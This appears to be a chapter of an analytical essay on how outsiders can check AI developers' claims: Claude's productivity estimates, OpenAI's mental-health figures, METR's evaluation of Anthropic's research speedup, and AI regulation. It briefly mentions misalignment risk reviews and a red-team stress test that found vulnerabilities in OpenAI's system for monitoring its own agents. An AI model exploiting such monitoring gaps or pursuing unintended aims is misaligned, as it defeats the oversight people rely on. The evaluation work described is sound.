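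| Security flaws found | Reports on flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Flaws that software makers have fixed and credited |

### Claude's estimate of the time Claude saves

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, cuts the time a task takes by about 80%. That figure is based on Claude's estimates, not on timing users. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from free accounts and two paid plans on its Claude.ai chat service. It gave Claude the transcripts and asked the model to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude.

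The saving is 1 minus the time with AI divided by the time without it. In one example, users finished curriculum planning in 11 minutes, and Claude estimated that the same work would take a professional 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and took the median estimate for each task. On average, the work would have taken 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages.

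Anthropic checked the first estimate in two ways. It reworded the request, ran each version on 1,800 conversations, and found that the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's estimates were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. The company also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 programming tasks. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the programmers had in advance (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50), and Anthropic called Claude's estimates only slightly worse. But on the other measure, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and recorded times, Claude scored 0.46 and the programmers 0.67. Squaring these correlations shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation and the programmers' for about 45%.

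Neither check covered the minutes that users spent with Claude. Anthropic presumably knows when each message arrived, so it could compare Claude's estimates of that time with the message timestamps.

The 80% also leaves out some of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't count the time people spend checking or finishing Claude's output after the chat ends. Its request to Claude assumed that the assistant had completed the task. People tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well, and some would never have done the work otherwise, like the civil servants who made extra summaries. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and that one found a loss.

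### What an outsider can recompute

Anthropic then calculated that current models could raise American labour productivity by 1.8% a year over ten years if the whole economy adopted them. For each task, it took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it. It weighted the result by the task's share of the job, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all American wages. It counted tasks missing from the sample as zero.

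An 80% time saving makes a task five times faster, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A total gain of about 18% over the decade therefore implies that tasks making up about 11% of paid working time, weighted by wages, would become five times faster (0.18 ÷ 1.61). An outsider can hold the 11% fixed and vary Claude's time estimates for the average task, which are about 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it.

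| Assumption about the average task | Time saved | Productivity gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 80% | 1.8% |
| Users also spend 15 minutes checking the result | 63% | 1.1% |
| A professional would need 45 minutes, not 90 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 27% | 0.3% |

The calculation is approximate because it treats every task as average. Halving the professional's time is a larger cut than Anthropic's own evidence supports, since that evidence suggested true times may be slightly shorter than Claude's estimates. But fifteen minutes is not much time to check a legal document.

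Anthropic itself has since revised the number. *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a blog post by Gend, a company that sells AI services, reports that accounting for how often Claude fails at tasks lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. According to *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the later research, Anthropic found in two million conversations that Claude speeds up complex tasks more but succeeds at them less often. Outsiders could have guessed that failures would reduce the gain, but only Anthropic had the conversations needed to estimate by how much.

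Outsiders can check some of the claims without Anthropic's permission. The wage data and task catalogue are public, and Anthropic published its prompts to Claude in full and shares aggregate data through its Economic Index, so an outsider can redo the weighting or try a different model as the judge. To test the time estimates, researchers could recruit office workers, time them on real tasks with and without Claude, and run the published prompts on the transcripts. If Claude's estimates differed from the measured times by a consistent proportion, the researchers could correct the 80% figure.

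### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

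Such a low base rate makes the estimate sensitive to small classification errors. If the tool that sorts conversations wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no such signs, it would produce about 800,000 false cases, two thirds of the published total. If it missed half of the real cases, the true number could be higher than the published one. To test the estimate, someone outside the company would have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and privacy protections rightly make that difficult.

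The benefit claim was about the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, responses that fell short of the company's standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also ran the old and new models on sets of test conversations, and The Decoder reported the share of answers that met its standards:

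| Test conversations about | Before | After | Fall in answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The test scores do not show how ChatGPT usually behaves. In a technical supplement, OpenAI said it had built the newer tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates progress. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so a model that failed a question once will sometimes pass it later without having improved. This is regression to the mean again. It can't account for a jump from 27% to 92%, but it could account for part of a smaller one.

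The failure rate in real conversations before the change is missing. If 5% of the 1.2 million people had received a poor answer each week, a 65% fall would reduce them from 60,000 to 21,000. If half had, the fall would be from 600,000 to 210,000, which is a bigger improvement but leaves ten times as many people with poor answers.

Outside clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer poor ones than GPT-4o, an earlier model. That is a smaller gain than 65% to 80%, but the two figures come from different model comparisons and methods, so neither disproves the other. The clinicians' review is stronger evidence because people rather than software judged the answers, although OpenAI chose both the clinicians and the answers.

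An outsider can write similar conversations, put them to the current ChatGPT and ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Comparing the results with an older model's is harder, because once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the "before" half of the test. Claims that a new model gives fewer false answers are hard to check for the same reason, so testers should save answers from each version while it is available.

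Even a perfect score would show only that ChatGPT answered as OpenAI and its advisers thought best, not whether anyone got help. OpenAI has disclosed that a California court joined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, which may bring out relevant records. The company's later announcements, including one on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over a conversation, still cite internal testing.

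### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Developers also claim that their models help them build better models. Such a claim can appeal to investors, but faster improvement also leaves less time to make the models safe. Anthropic therefore had a reason to report a large speedup as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which gave it a reason not to report too large a one.

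In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic described its research as "significantly faster" because of AI, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR, the nonprofit behind the programmer trials, was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was literally true of that indicator, but "about double" would have told readers more.

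METR then made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

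The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. The ratio is too high if the earlier period was unusually slow, a possibility METR itself raised.

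METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. On the central estimate, AI therefore accounts for a speedup of about 1.8 times. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a percentage. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because an experiment that takes an hour to write can still wait days to run. Its earlier trial would also suggest caution about the polls.

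Outsiders can partly check a lab's claims without its help. METR researcher Thomas Kwa made a personal estimate of the AI speedup using figures Anthropic had published about its code, though colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Outsiders can also calculate limits on the speedup. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI doesn't speed up that half, even instant coding could at most double their output.

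In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested only public models, and measured how long the tasks that models can complete would take skilled humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. A speedup on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate the speedup of research as a whole.

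Outsiders who see only a lab's public models also learn of its progress late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that released models alone show a single jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the sustained acceleration appears only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks the danger is extreme, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

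The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not need a lab's consent for its 10 November update, but it relied on a measurement from inside one. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up that lab's research. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) reports that the group expects automated researchers to outperform leading unaided human teams during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Any error in the estimated speedup would affect the forecast date, and readers can't check the part of the estimate that the lab keeps secret.

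### Security flaws that nobody can see yet

Developers increasingly report how many security flaws their models have found in other people's software. They have good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, most of them still unfixed. It published hashes of some of the withheld reports and promised to release the documents after the software makers had dealt with the flaws.

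When Anthropic releases one of those reports, a matching hash will show that the company had written exactly that text by April. The hash won't show that the flaw is real or serious, or that the model found it without much human help. Anthropic also chose which reports to hash, so matching hashes would support those findings but not the total of thousands.

Anthropic also had security experts review 198 of the reports, and the experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 4 percentage points, but the result extends to the other reports only if Anthropic chose the 198 at random.

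The software makers hold the best independent records. They know how many reports they received, how many they accepted and how long they spent rejecting the others. An outsider could ask several large projects for those counts and compare them with the developer's total.

### On what terms evaluators get in

Evaluators such as METR see more than the public because developers let them, so the agreement between the two affects what readers learn. The terms changed quickly during 2026:

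| METR's work with Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August risk report's section on misalignment, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact it |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal scores, training data and staff | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |
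| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | No veto over publishing the risk analysis |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions in the review of misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend), and that their conclusions did not change. But in the assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see that METR had more evidence but could not judge its quality.

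Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends letting outside evaluators see confidential material and report their conclusions. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish material that would help malicious actors or rivals. It also requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six embedded METR evaluators company hardware and office space.

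The reviews have found faults that no reader could have seen. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. It also judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models reviewed was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

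METR has more reason to be honest than the auditors Gujarat's factories hired. It is funded by donations, not fees, and has a policy on conflicts of interest. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But developers give it access to models and let it use them for free, and a lab that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. Nobody assigns evaluators to labs at random, and no second team repeats their measurements.

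Access to the data also can't make a vague claim checkable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. The same argument applies to claims about benefits, such as "significantly faster". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

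An evaluator also depends on staff who will answer its questions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns or speaking out.

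The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about what staff send to an outside body and still enforce it in a way that makes others afraid to talk. The messages, the policy and the investigation's findings would settle the matter, but OpenAI holds most of this evidence. OpenAI still allowed some outside scrutiny. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring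 its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

An outsider who reads an evaluator's report should ask whether the company chose the staff the evaluator interviewed, whether a manager sat in, and what protection the staff had if their answers were unwelcome.

### What the new laws require

Four laws now bear on the most advanced models:

| Law | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
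| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |
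| The EU's AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require such audits. It is the closest thing in American AI law to an audit office, but it will produce no audits until 2028.

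All four laws are about safety, and most benefit claims fall outside them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines by events such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's claim of an 80% saving is not about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's claim about distressed users concerns safety in the ordinary sense, but it also falls outside the definition because the law does not cover harm that happens to people one at a time.

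The claim about research speed is different because Anthropic made it in a risk report, as part of an argument that the danger was low. A misleading number there could therefore count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53. A company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic gave the same number only to investors, as evidence of how productive its engineers are, the law would probably not apply.

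SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, so a state investigator could later compare the two versions. No similar rule applies to developers' blog posts about productivity.

The law's protection for whistleblowers is also limited. It covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

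The European Commission can request documents and test a model to check whether the provider is obeying the AI Act or to investigate large-scale risks. It could therefore see records relevant to a claim about the model's benefits, but it isn't responsible for checking whether a model saves anyone time.

Benefit claims fall under older laws instead, such as the substantiation rule that the FTC enforced against Evolv. Anthropic now also answers to shareholders, following a recent public offering mentioned by Newsroom America. Securities law would cover a materially misleading statement to investors about productivity, even if no one's safety was at stake.

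### Where the comparison with public agencies fails

The DWP published a lift for its Advances Model but withheld the number of requests it flagged, and OpenAI published a fall in poor answers without the rate it fell from. The DWP withholds details because it fears that fraudsters would learn to avoid its model, and Anthropic does so because it fears that rivals would learn to train theirs faster. Both are right about some details, but a total or a ratio rarely reveals much, and a rival could hardly use a figure like 1.97 to build a better model.

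A sceptic whom the department refuses can complain to a regulator and then go to a tribunal, which may demand evidence of the harm, as the one in Thomas Elsbury's case did. Nobody has that right against Anthropic. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the court list or the payment ledger, because the other party to a chatbot conversation is a private user who keeps no count.

The developers are easier to check than the DWP in one respect, because anyone with an account can ask ChatGPT or Claude a thousand questions and publish the answers. Nobody outside the DWP can send the Advances Model invented requests to see which ones it flags.
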